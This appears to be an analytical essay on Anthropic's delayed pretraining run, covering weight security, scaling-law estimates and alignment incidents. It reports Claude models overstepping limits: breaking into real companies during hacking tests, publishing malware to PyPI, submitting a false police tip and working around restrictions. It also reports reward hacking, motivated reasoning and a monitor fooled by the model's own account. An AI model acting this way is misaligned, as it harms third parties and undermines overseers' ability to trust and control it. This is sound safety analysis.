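Fixing 18,000 issues takes a lot of work, and some of those issues could have helped an attacker. Fixing them may matter more now that attackers use AI to search for flaws, because an attacker's AI would probably find the same flaws that a company's AI finds easily. Once those are fixed, the attacker has to look for flaws that are harder to find.

The number is much weaker evidence about whether someone could still steal the weights. An "issue" might be a serious flaw in the system that controls access to the weights, or an outdated program on a computer that has no connection to them. The figure comes without a breakdown by severity or a count of the issues that Anthropic has found but not yet fixed. A high count could mean that the company searched thoroughly, that its systems were in poor condition, or both.

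The total also doesn't include flaws that nobody has found. To estimate how many there are, two teams can search the same system independently and compare their lists. In a hypothetical example, one team finds 200 flaws, the other finds 150, and 30 flaws appear on both lists. The second team has therefore found 15 per cent of the flaws on the first team's list. If it has also found 15 per cent of all the flaws, the system has about 1,000, of which the two teams together have found 320. This method tends to underestimate the total when some flaws are much harder to find than others, as is usually the case.

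Even a good estimate of the remaining flaws would not measure resistance to theft, because an attacker needs only one open route to the weights, and a single fix can close many routes if they all pass through the same point. A simulated theft would be more informative. Anthropic could give a skilled team a fixed budget and several months to copy a dummy weight file, then report how far the team got and how soon the defenders noticed. The result could also be roughly compared with RAND's levels.

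EconoTimes reports a separate count of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Anthropic has confirmed that 629 of them, or about 12 per cent, now have patches. Anthropic reported these flaws to the maintainers of other people's software, so the low share of patches does not show how many of its own flaws it has fixed. The two counts could be indirectly connected, since Anthropic, like most technology companies, probably uses some open-source software with unpatched flaws.

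### What the risk reports add

Since February the policy has required Anthropic to publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the measures against them. These reports contain little about weight security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on it that takes up less than a page (p. 82). The section is in an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of AI, among measures for blocking harmful actions by models. An earlier 2026 risk report listed weight security among Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons. The August placement suggests that the company now also regards weight security as a defence against its own models, which is consistent with the concern in its August post about models hacking their way out.

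Keeping such sections short protects the defences, but outsiders can learn little from them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that the report gives hacking no chapter or risk rating of its own, because the policy does not include it among its four main threats. Yet the commentary identifies hacking as the largest cause of changes throughout the report, including in the part on weight security. This leaves a gap in the policy, because a large improvement in hacking ability makes a model more attractive to steal but does not by itself trigger a higher security standard.

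According to the same commentary, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Classifiers do not protect weights from theft, but the episode is a reason for outsiders to test the company's other controls as well. The commentary interprets Anthropic's report and does not test the controls itself. The policy provides for outside experts to review the risk reports, and they could examine weight security if they had enough access.

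### What could improve in six weeks, and what will take years

Anthropic's plans give some idea of what a short delay could achieve, though the time estimates here are inferences. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that the company says may change, and leaves out some details that could help attackers.

Six weeks is probably enough to make progress on work that mainly reconfigures existing systems, such as moving the next training run into a restricted cluster, removing more standing access to the weights, reviewing every approved route for outgoing traffic and repairing known serious flaws. The spring security effort took most teams from early April to early summer, so six weeks might allow roughly half as much work at the same intensity. Anthropic could also run a simulated theft, although it would then need to fix whatever the exercise revealed.

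One goal in Anthropic's roadmap is due by 1 January 2027, at about the same time as the delayed run. By then, the company aims to have moved towards keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and having AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Such records would help Anthropic notice an employee who misused legitimate access, a threat that ASL-3 largely doesn't protect against. They would help less against someone who attacked the hardware directly in another company's data centre.

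Anthropic also has a broader list of security measures, covering many parts of its systems, and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building more of its own. These would reduce its dependence on cloud providers, but Anthropic would have to guard them itself. Part of this work will probably be incomplete when training begins in January, unless the company extends the delay by months, but some of the measures could still be in place before the model is finished.

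Isolating the weights from outside networks will take longer. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security practices, partly to measure how much those practices would slow its staff down. It had also begun to introduce some of the necessary controls, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. But the prototype work had not focused on physical security, and a prototype is much easier to isolate than an entire company's research.

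Protecting the weights against an employee recruited by an attacker or a hostile data-centre operator is also likely to take years, because it requires thorough staff vetting and better chips for confidential computing. Anthropic cannot achieve either by reassigning engineers for six weeks, and it depends partly on its suppliers for the chips.

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Its policy recommends that the whole industry protect models at that level with security roughly in line with SL4. The postponed run could therefore produce a model that needs SL4 while Anthropic is still working on improvements due in July.

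## What control over a model's behaviour means, and where Claude has fallen short

Protecting the weights stops other people from taking Claude, but it has much less effect on what Claude does while Anthropic is running it. Amodei's other reason for the delay concerns this behaviour.

"Control" over a model's behaviour can mean shaping what the model is disposed to do (alignment), limiting what it is able to do (access limits), noticing what it does (monitoring), or limiting what users can get out of it (misuse classifiers). Amodei named alignment in his stated reason for the delay.

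In its safety roadmap, Anthropic ties alignment to its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act. The roadmap puts dangerous use of the models under a separate heading, "safeguards", which covers use inside Anthropic as well as by customers.

A classifier can stop a model whose alignment has failed, as a hacking exercise from 2026 illustrates. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to attack a made-up company in a simulation, but the model reached the real internet and published malicious software there. This was an alignment failure, because nobody had asked it to attack real systems. Anthropic later found that the misuse classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the attack, because they check the model's output as well as the user's request. One kind of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the attack because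 it accepted the model's statement that everything was simulated.

Conversely, a well-aligned model may help a criminal who gives it a plausible cover story, and then the developer has to rely on a classifier to block the answer.

### Break-ins during hacking tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records from 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

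All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how good a model is at hacking. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. To measure the models' full ability, Anthropic ran them with their usual safety training but without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released products. It told them that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they could reach the internet without breaking out of anything because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises.

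| Model | What it did | Harm | What it did when the systems seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | Took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data and deleted records | Recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software | Fifteen outside systems ran the package; the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
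| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach its fictional one | Broke into one company's web application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The package could have done much more damage. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware.

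Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and found the three cases a day later. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed them either, although the earliest case dated from April.

The first search also missed a case. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during another of Irregular's exercises, after it was unable to abort its task. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out and found no other case as serious.

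The runs in these four cases each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching them live would have had plenty of time to intervene.

### Cases without a misconfigured test

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, again without its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's brief account doesn't describe the harm or how the institute discovered it.

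This case is harder to blame on a faulty test environment, because the institute deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic has since asked outside organisations to keep hacking tests off the internet by default when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. If a test needs a connection, Anthropic and the tester will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted targets. Anthropic has also promised a separate assessment of the institute's case.

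The cases that Anthropic reported on 9 October happened in a wider range of work than the earlier break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind an access restriction or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

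One case involved a police website for unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in the site's form for tips about a homicide. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area". The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

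Anthropic found these cases in a review of its models' activity that it began in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Сизов also reports that Anthropic acknowledges its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer. Customers use AI agents for these skills.

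Anthropic notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and said it was modifying its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This stops models from harming real websites during tests, but it does not change how they are inclined to behave, and it makes the tests less like the work customers give Claude.

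The October cases also weaken one of Anthropic's reassurances. In September the company judged that the misaligned behaviour in the break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The behaviour in the October report was less serious, so it does not directly contradict that judgement. But Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, instead of stopping. A similar tendency contributed to the break-ins, and in these cases it appeared in tasks unrelated to hacking.

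### How Anthropic explains the break-ins

In July, Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they might reasonably have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

By 31 August Anthropic had settled on a broader diagnosis of one failure in operational security and two faults in the models' alignment. The operational failure was relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had properly checked that the environment was sealed, the instructions did not define which systems the model could attack, and no monitor was ready to interrupt a run. The alignment faults were motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence so that the task can continue, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

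In September Anthropic retracted part of its July account after a series of experiments, mostly on the Mythos 5 case. It wrote that it should not have used what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones. Researchers took the results of the model's actions during the run and showed them one at a time, without the surrounding history, to other copies of the model. These copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. So it could interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

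Another experiment tested whether the model would have behaved differently if it had taken the evidence seriously. The researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment hardly changed, at about 45 per cent. When the researchers explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original way of publishing the package. In 22 per cent of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

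The model's stated beliefs about where it was changed as the evidence improved, but its actions did not change until the evidence was conclusive. This is the strongest reason to treat the case as an alignment failure. If the model had simply been mistaken about where it was, better evidence should have changed what it did.

The researchers also tried reminding the model to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40 per cent when three steps of its work came in between, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two cases it studied in depth. An instruction given once, hours earlier, may therefore do little to stop a model that has already gone off course, though it might prevent the model from going off course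 in the first place.

The replays in these experiments started partway through runs that had already gone wrong, which may have made further harm more likely. Anthropic also used AI models to classify most of the results and to simulate some of the systems' replies. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions, such as with and without a reminder, than in any single percentage.

It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 was in some sense deceiving itself or was misleading its overseers. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. But when researchers interrupted the run to ask about possible harm, the model acknowledged it 27 per cent of the time if they presented the question as a private note, and 13 per cent of the time otherwise. Tools for interpreting the model's internal state gave only weak signs that it differed from what the model wrote.

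The two alignment faults affected some models more than others. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal research model looked best in July because it had stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most replays of its run, so its stopping may have been partly luck.

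In all of these cases the models were working on the task they had been given. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight. This makes the incidents less alarming than if a model had acted on plans of its own, but the affected companies still suffered the intrusions.

### What Anthropic changed in training

Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents. If a reinforcement learning task is impossible to complete honestly, a model can earn a high score only by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The model may then learn to get past obstacles by any available means.

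To test this explanation, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The model before this training and several publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree.

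The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can produce this kind of behaviour, but weaker evidence about what happened to Mythos 5, because the 80 environments were a concentrated selection of bad ones. Anthropic later searched its models' training for the origin of motivated reasoning, which it now calls biased reasoning, and found no definitive cause. The behaviour appeared in training runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

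The cleanup of reinforcement learning environments planned for the delay should help most with Claude's willingness to do harm to complete a task. For biased reasoning, the evidence favours adding alignment training, which seems to work even though Anthropic hasn't found the cause of the bias.

Anthropic had been trying to fix its environments long before the incidents:

- In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. For example, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Training resumed from an earlier checkpoint with altered environments.
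- By spring Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks.
- After the July disclosures it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a new monitor for them. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting manual review.

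Before it postponed the pretraining run, Anthropic had also held up reinforcement learning earlier in 2026 because of how its models behaved. In those cases, the company could identify particular environments and repair them.

Another reason for the spring overhaul was that Anthropic had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, in some runs. Developers try to avoid this because a model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score while hiding what drives its behaviour, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic has added technical measures to make the mistake less likely.

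Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is making these warnings harder to dismiss.

### What Anthropic changed in oversight

The main addition is a classifier that monitors tests in real time. If a model aggressively probes the limits of its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning and modified it so that training would not encourage models to evade it. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents.

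Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to certain practices. Before a test, they should confirm that the environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task often looks for a way around it. They should also state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". In the July cases, Anthropic had only told the models that they had no internet access, so when that turned out to be false, the models had no rule against using it.

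Anthropic tested its safeguards on the records of the three July cases. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that supervise autonomous work in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. The monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards also caught two, but missed the Mythos 5 case. That miss is worrying because alignment and monitoring are supposed to be separate layers of protection, yet the fault that led the model to do harm also misled the monitor.

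These results are probably better than Anthropic should expect next time, since it built some of the monitors after learning what had gone wrong. Before July, it had never run a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has now added such a test and expects other gaps remain.

### What the latest test results measure

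Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Several such scores are available for recent Claude models. Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 case in a simulation and ran newer models through it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The security company Gray Swan publishes its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

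| Test | What the researchers counted | Claude models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreated hacking exercise, September | Runs with a severely harmful action, when the only solution lay outside the permitted limits | Mythos 5: about 80%; Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% | None |
| Weakened sandbox, November | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% | None |
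| Gray Swan, December | Runs in which an agent cheated on its task, across 25 scenarios | Fable 5.2: 4.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Grok 4.7: 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |

The recreated exercise does not measure how often Claude would knowingly attack a real system. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. They might have stopped on the real internet, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is unsure how concerning the 30 per cent figure is.

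The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in the weakened sandbox is large enough to suggest a real improvement in this behaviour. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much. Even in a hypothetical test with 1,000 independent scenarios, chance alone could move a rate of 3.1 per cent by about one percentage point in either direction.

The 3.1 per cent figure does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 would cross a boundary in ordinary work, where the barriers should be stronger and the temptations fewer. It also does not measure how much harm the model would do after crossing one. Using a stray file to finish a task and using a stolen password to enter another company's database could each count as one scenario. A low rate can still produce many failures when a company runs many agents. If an agent met 100 independent situations like those in the test, it would have about a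 96 per cent chance of crossing a boundary at least once.

Mythos 5.2's suspicion of being tested makes the result harder to interpret. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the model, an automated judge linked this suspicion to a choice the model made.

Gray Swan's result is useful because an outside company ran the same tests on several developers' models. Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often as the best model but far less often than the worst. The cheating rate doesn't measure harm, though, because a model can fake a test result without endangering anyone, or do serious damage while following the rules of its task.

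The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, Fable 5.2 could reach roughly 4 per cent either by cheating every time in one of the 25 scenarios and almost never in the others, or by cheating in one run out of 25 in every scenario. Anthropic could probably trace the first pattern to a specific weakness in training, while the second would suggest a more general disposition, which would be harder to fix.

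Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in normal use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. If the same is true of Claude, the rates in the table may overstate how often it misbehaves for customers. Anthropic's most serious surprises in 2026, however, came from models behaving worse than its tests had suggested. Its audits before release had not revealed that misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5 was present, and it learned of the problem only by searching records of what its models had already done.

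## Why the safeguards are wanted before pretraining and not only before release

A developer could train a model under ordinary precautions and add stronger ones before customers get access. Many companies promise something stricter. METR's comparison of safety policies lists commitments to halt a model's development, as well as its deployment, if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right protections exist. Under such a commitment, training goes ahead until tests show a reason to stop, whereas Anthropic required better protection before training started.

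Amodei says little about why the start of training is the right moment. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he proposes a law that would make companies assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. The law would also let the government block training that poses an unacceptable risk. To justify acting this early, the argument needs four claims, which Amodei supports to different degrees:

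- **Someone can steal a model's weights as soon as checkpoints exist.** Amodei implies this by giving the security of the next model's weights as a reason to wait.
- **A model can do harm while only its developer is using it.** Amodei comes close to stating this when explaining why Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one model, in a passage that Johnson quotes.
- **Some choices that affect alignment come before or during pretraining.** Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how carefully it is trained", but this could refer to any stage of training.
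- **Stopping a large run, or rebuilding its computing cluster, is costly.** This claim is a reconstruction. Amodei's paragraph on the delay doesn't mention it.

### How good a half-trained model is

The value of a stolen checkpoint depends on how close it is to the finished model. Researchers track pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose authors included Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, found that loss *L* falls slowly and regularly as the amount of computation *C* grows:

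*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Training a model with half the computation multiplies its loss by 2^0.05, an increase of only about 3.5 per cent.

Anthropic's own figures show roughly how much difference 3.5 per cent makes. On 4 December Kaplan published the losses of the company's models since 2023. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports them in detail. The lowest, 0.225, belongs to an unreleased model from November. The table uses that model to represent a finished run and applies the 2020 law to earlier points in its training.

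| Share of computation used | Loss above final value | Estimated loss | Claude model with a similar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 26% | 0.283 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (0.279) |
| 1/10 | 12% | 0.252 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 (0.250) |
| 1/4 | 7.2% | 0.241 | Opus 5.5, September 2026 (0.243) |
| 1/2 | 3.5% | 0.233 | Unreleased model, September 2026 (0.231) |

On this estimate, the halfway checkpoint would predict text better than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, which has a loss of 0.237.

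The 3.5 per cent gap also looks small when converted into time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. OpenAI's latest internal model has a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, so a 3.5 per cent difference equals about two months of progress at the 2026 rate, or more than a year at the earlier rate. Anthropic's losses between April and November also imply a gap of about two months.

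Outside estimates usually put the largest pretraining runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform*, a forum post (gw, 2026). If Anthropic had started on 20 November, six weeks before 1 January, a run of that length would have reached its midpoint in January. The company might then have been protecting a partly trained model by the time it now plans to start.

### Why the calculation is rough

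The 2020 law was based on models much smaller than today's, and its authors expected it to break down at some larger scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such laws as local empirical models because the exponent varies between settings. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also found an exponent of about 0.05, but *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found about 0.032 at the largest scales it tested. With the lower exponent, the halfway gap shrinks to 2.2 per cent.

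Another source of error has the opposite effect. Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of computation can bring loss below a certain floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out this floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size. Doubling the exponent to 0.1 would raise the gap to at most 7.2 per cent, because that percentage would apply only to the part of the loss above the floor. Even with a 7.2 per cent gap, the halfway checkpoint would have a loss of about 0.241, slightly better than Opus 5.5.

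A checkpoint taken halfway through a run also differs from a model that finished training on half the computation. The law describes models sized to suit the computation used to train them, whereas a halfway checkpoint comes from a model sized for twice as much. Engineers also usually shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which noticeably lowers the loss. The halfway checkpoint has not reached that stage, so its loss would be higher than the table suggests. A thief with suitable data and chips could achieve much of the same reduction with a comparatively short period of extra training.

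Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. They scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

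A thief who took a checkpoint would get none of this post-training, so a criminal group might not be able to do much with it, but a state or a rival AI company could do the post-training itself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says it is plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a checkpoint is worth most to the best-resourced attackers, including some state programmes that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover.

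The gap between loss and capability also makes it risky to rely on a commitment to halt training if tests reveal a dangerous ability. Tests on a raw checkpoint could miss abilities that later training would bring out. To find them, the developer would have to post-train copies of the checkpoint while the main run continued.

### Whether an early checkpoint is worth stealing

A model is of little use to anyone in its first days of training, but this probably doesn't last long. Going by the table, a run like November's would reach about the same loss as Mythos Preview after a tenth of the run's computation. In June Amodei called Mythos Preview evidence that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity". A checkpoint with the same loss would still need extensive post-training to become as good at hacking.

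A more serious objection is that Anthropic already stores better weights than the new run would produce in its first weeks. Suppose the postponed model reaches a loss of 0.213, which would repeat the improvement from Fable 5.2 to the November model. Under the 2020 law, its checkpoints would overtake the November model about a third of the way through the run, after four to six weeks. Until then, a thief would gain more by stealing the November model, which is finished and already in use inside Anthropic. The delay does not remove those weights, although any security improvements that cover all of Anthropic's systems would protect them too.

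If Anthropic started the run straight away and aimed to have better protection in place a month later, an attacker could get in before the protection arrived and wait for a later checkpoint. Someone who breaks into the cluster in the first week can stay hidden and copy the weights in the tenth. In week five, Anthropic would have to find and remove that intruder as well as keep new ones out, which is harder than securing an empty cluster.

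### Harm before release

The 2026 break-ins happened while Anthropic was testing its models, and one involved a research model the company had never released. Safeguards that apply only to customers would not have prevented the break-ins.

Internal use also involves the strongest models. According to 机器之心, the November model is the most capable one Anthropic currently deploys internally. It scored 186.3 on the company's version of the capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. Anthropic's staff and systems will probably encounter any dangerous abilities before customers do.

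Better pretraining may also make models harder to monitor. Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that as loss falls, its models can complete a wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve along with pretraining, which would offset some of this difficulty. The remaining difficulty is still a reason to strengthen monitoring before using a more strongly pretrained model.

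But this reason doesn't require Anthropic to delay pretraining. During pretraining, a model has no tools to act on other computers. The danger begins when staff test its checkpoints as agents, or when reinforcement learning lets it run programs. Anthropic could begin pretraining in November and withhold tools from the model until the monitors were ready, which would leave about three months to build them. The risk of harm in internal use justifies safeguards before testing and post-training, and Anthropic's limits on internal deployment already address part of that risk.

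### What pretraining data does to later alignment

Alignment could justify delaying pretraining itself if pretraining leaves tendencies that post-training can't fully remove. The most direct evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that a model learns how AI systems behave partly from what people write about them. If most of that writing describes AI deceiving or attacking people, the model may come to treat this as normal for an AI.

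To test this, they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Because they controlled the data, they could attribute differences in behaviour to that text with more confidence than if they had compared different companies' models.

Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

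A fall from 45 to 9 per cent is large, and it came from changing only the training data. The effect could be much smaller for the next Claude model, because frontier models are far larger than 6.9 billion parameters and go through much longer post-training, which may further weaken the influence of pretraining. The experiment also measured general misalignment and did not test whether the added text would stop an agent from working around a restriction ten hours into a task, which is closer to how Claude failed in 2026.

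Anthropic plans to clean its pretraining data during the delay. The experiment by Tice and colleagues offers some support for this. They conclude that discussion of AI in ordinary training data contributes to misalignment, so removing the worst of it should help. Developers have to remove text before the model trains on it, because they can't simply delete what the weights have already absorbed. But engineers could probably add documents about well-behaved AI later in the run, so Anthropic would not need to delay the start for that.

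Pretraining may also affect alignment by producing a stronger or weaker model. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. In automated audits, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Larger and better-pretrained models seemed to learn more from alignment training. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

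### The objection that post-training matters more

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", among other things. Kaplan also links some recent alignment failures to flawed reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, and intensive training can amplify a mistake in any of them.

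The model won't meet the environments until pretraining is over or nearly over, so Anthropic could repair them during the three or four months of the run. This is a strong objection to alignment as a reason for delaying pretraining. The best reply is that repairing the environments does nothing about tendencies the model has already picked up from its pretraining data, and Tice and colleagues found that some of those survive. That is a reason to finish cleaning the data before the run starts, but not to hold up the run for the rest of the alignment work.

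Kaplan raises a further problem with a different proposal, and it also applies to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies agree not to push pretraining loss below certain limits until they can monitor and understand their models better. Kaplan replies that limits on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put smaller models through heavier reinforcement learning, and considers that more dangerous. A company that delays pretraining its next model can likewise spend the time on more reinforcement learning for its existing models. Six weeks leaves little room for this, but if Anthropic extends the delay, what it does with its existing models will matter more.

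### What it costs to stop or rebuild

Pausing a run is technically simple, because engineers can save a checkpoint, use the chips for something else and continue later from the same point. But fixing a problem in the early data is expensive, because it means going back to a checkpoint from before the model read that data. If the problem was there from the start, the developer loses the whole run.

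Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Suppose the next run uses 10^26 operations and takes 100 days, with chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. It would use about 29,000 chips and cost about $140 million. Restarting from scratch at the midpoint would waste about $70 million and 50 days.

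The lost time would probably hurt Anthropic more than the lost money. In the paragraph StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei describes leading US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". But the risk of a restart is a weak reason to wait, because waiting already loses at least 42 days. Waiting would save time on average only if a run begun in November had more than about an 84 per cent chance of needing a restart halfway through. Smaller-scale research recovers some of the lost time, which lowers that figure somewhat.

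The work lost by stopping a run matters more for how the company is likely to behave. Before a run, somebody has to show that the safeguards are good enough to start, but once it is under way, stopping it requires showing that they are bad enough to justify giving up weeks of work. Even with the same evidence, a company under competitive pressure is more likely to carry on once the run has started. Amodei has a related view of legislation. Johnson reports that Amodei would rather block training until safeguards catch up than limit the computing power available for AI research, because blocking training gives companies an incentive to build safer technology.

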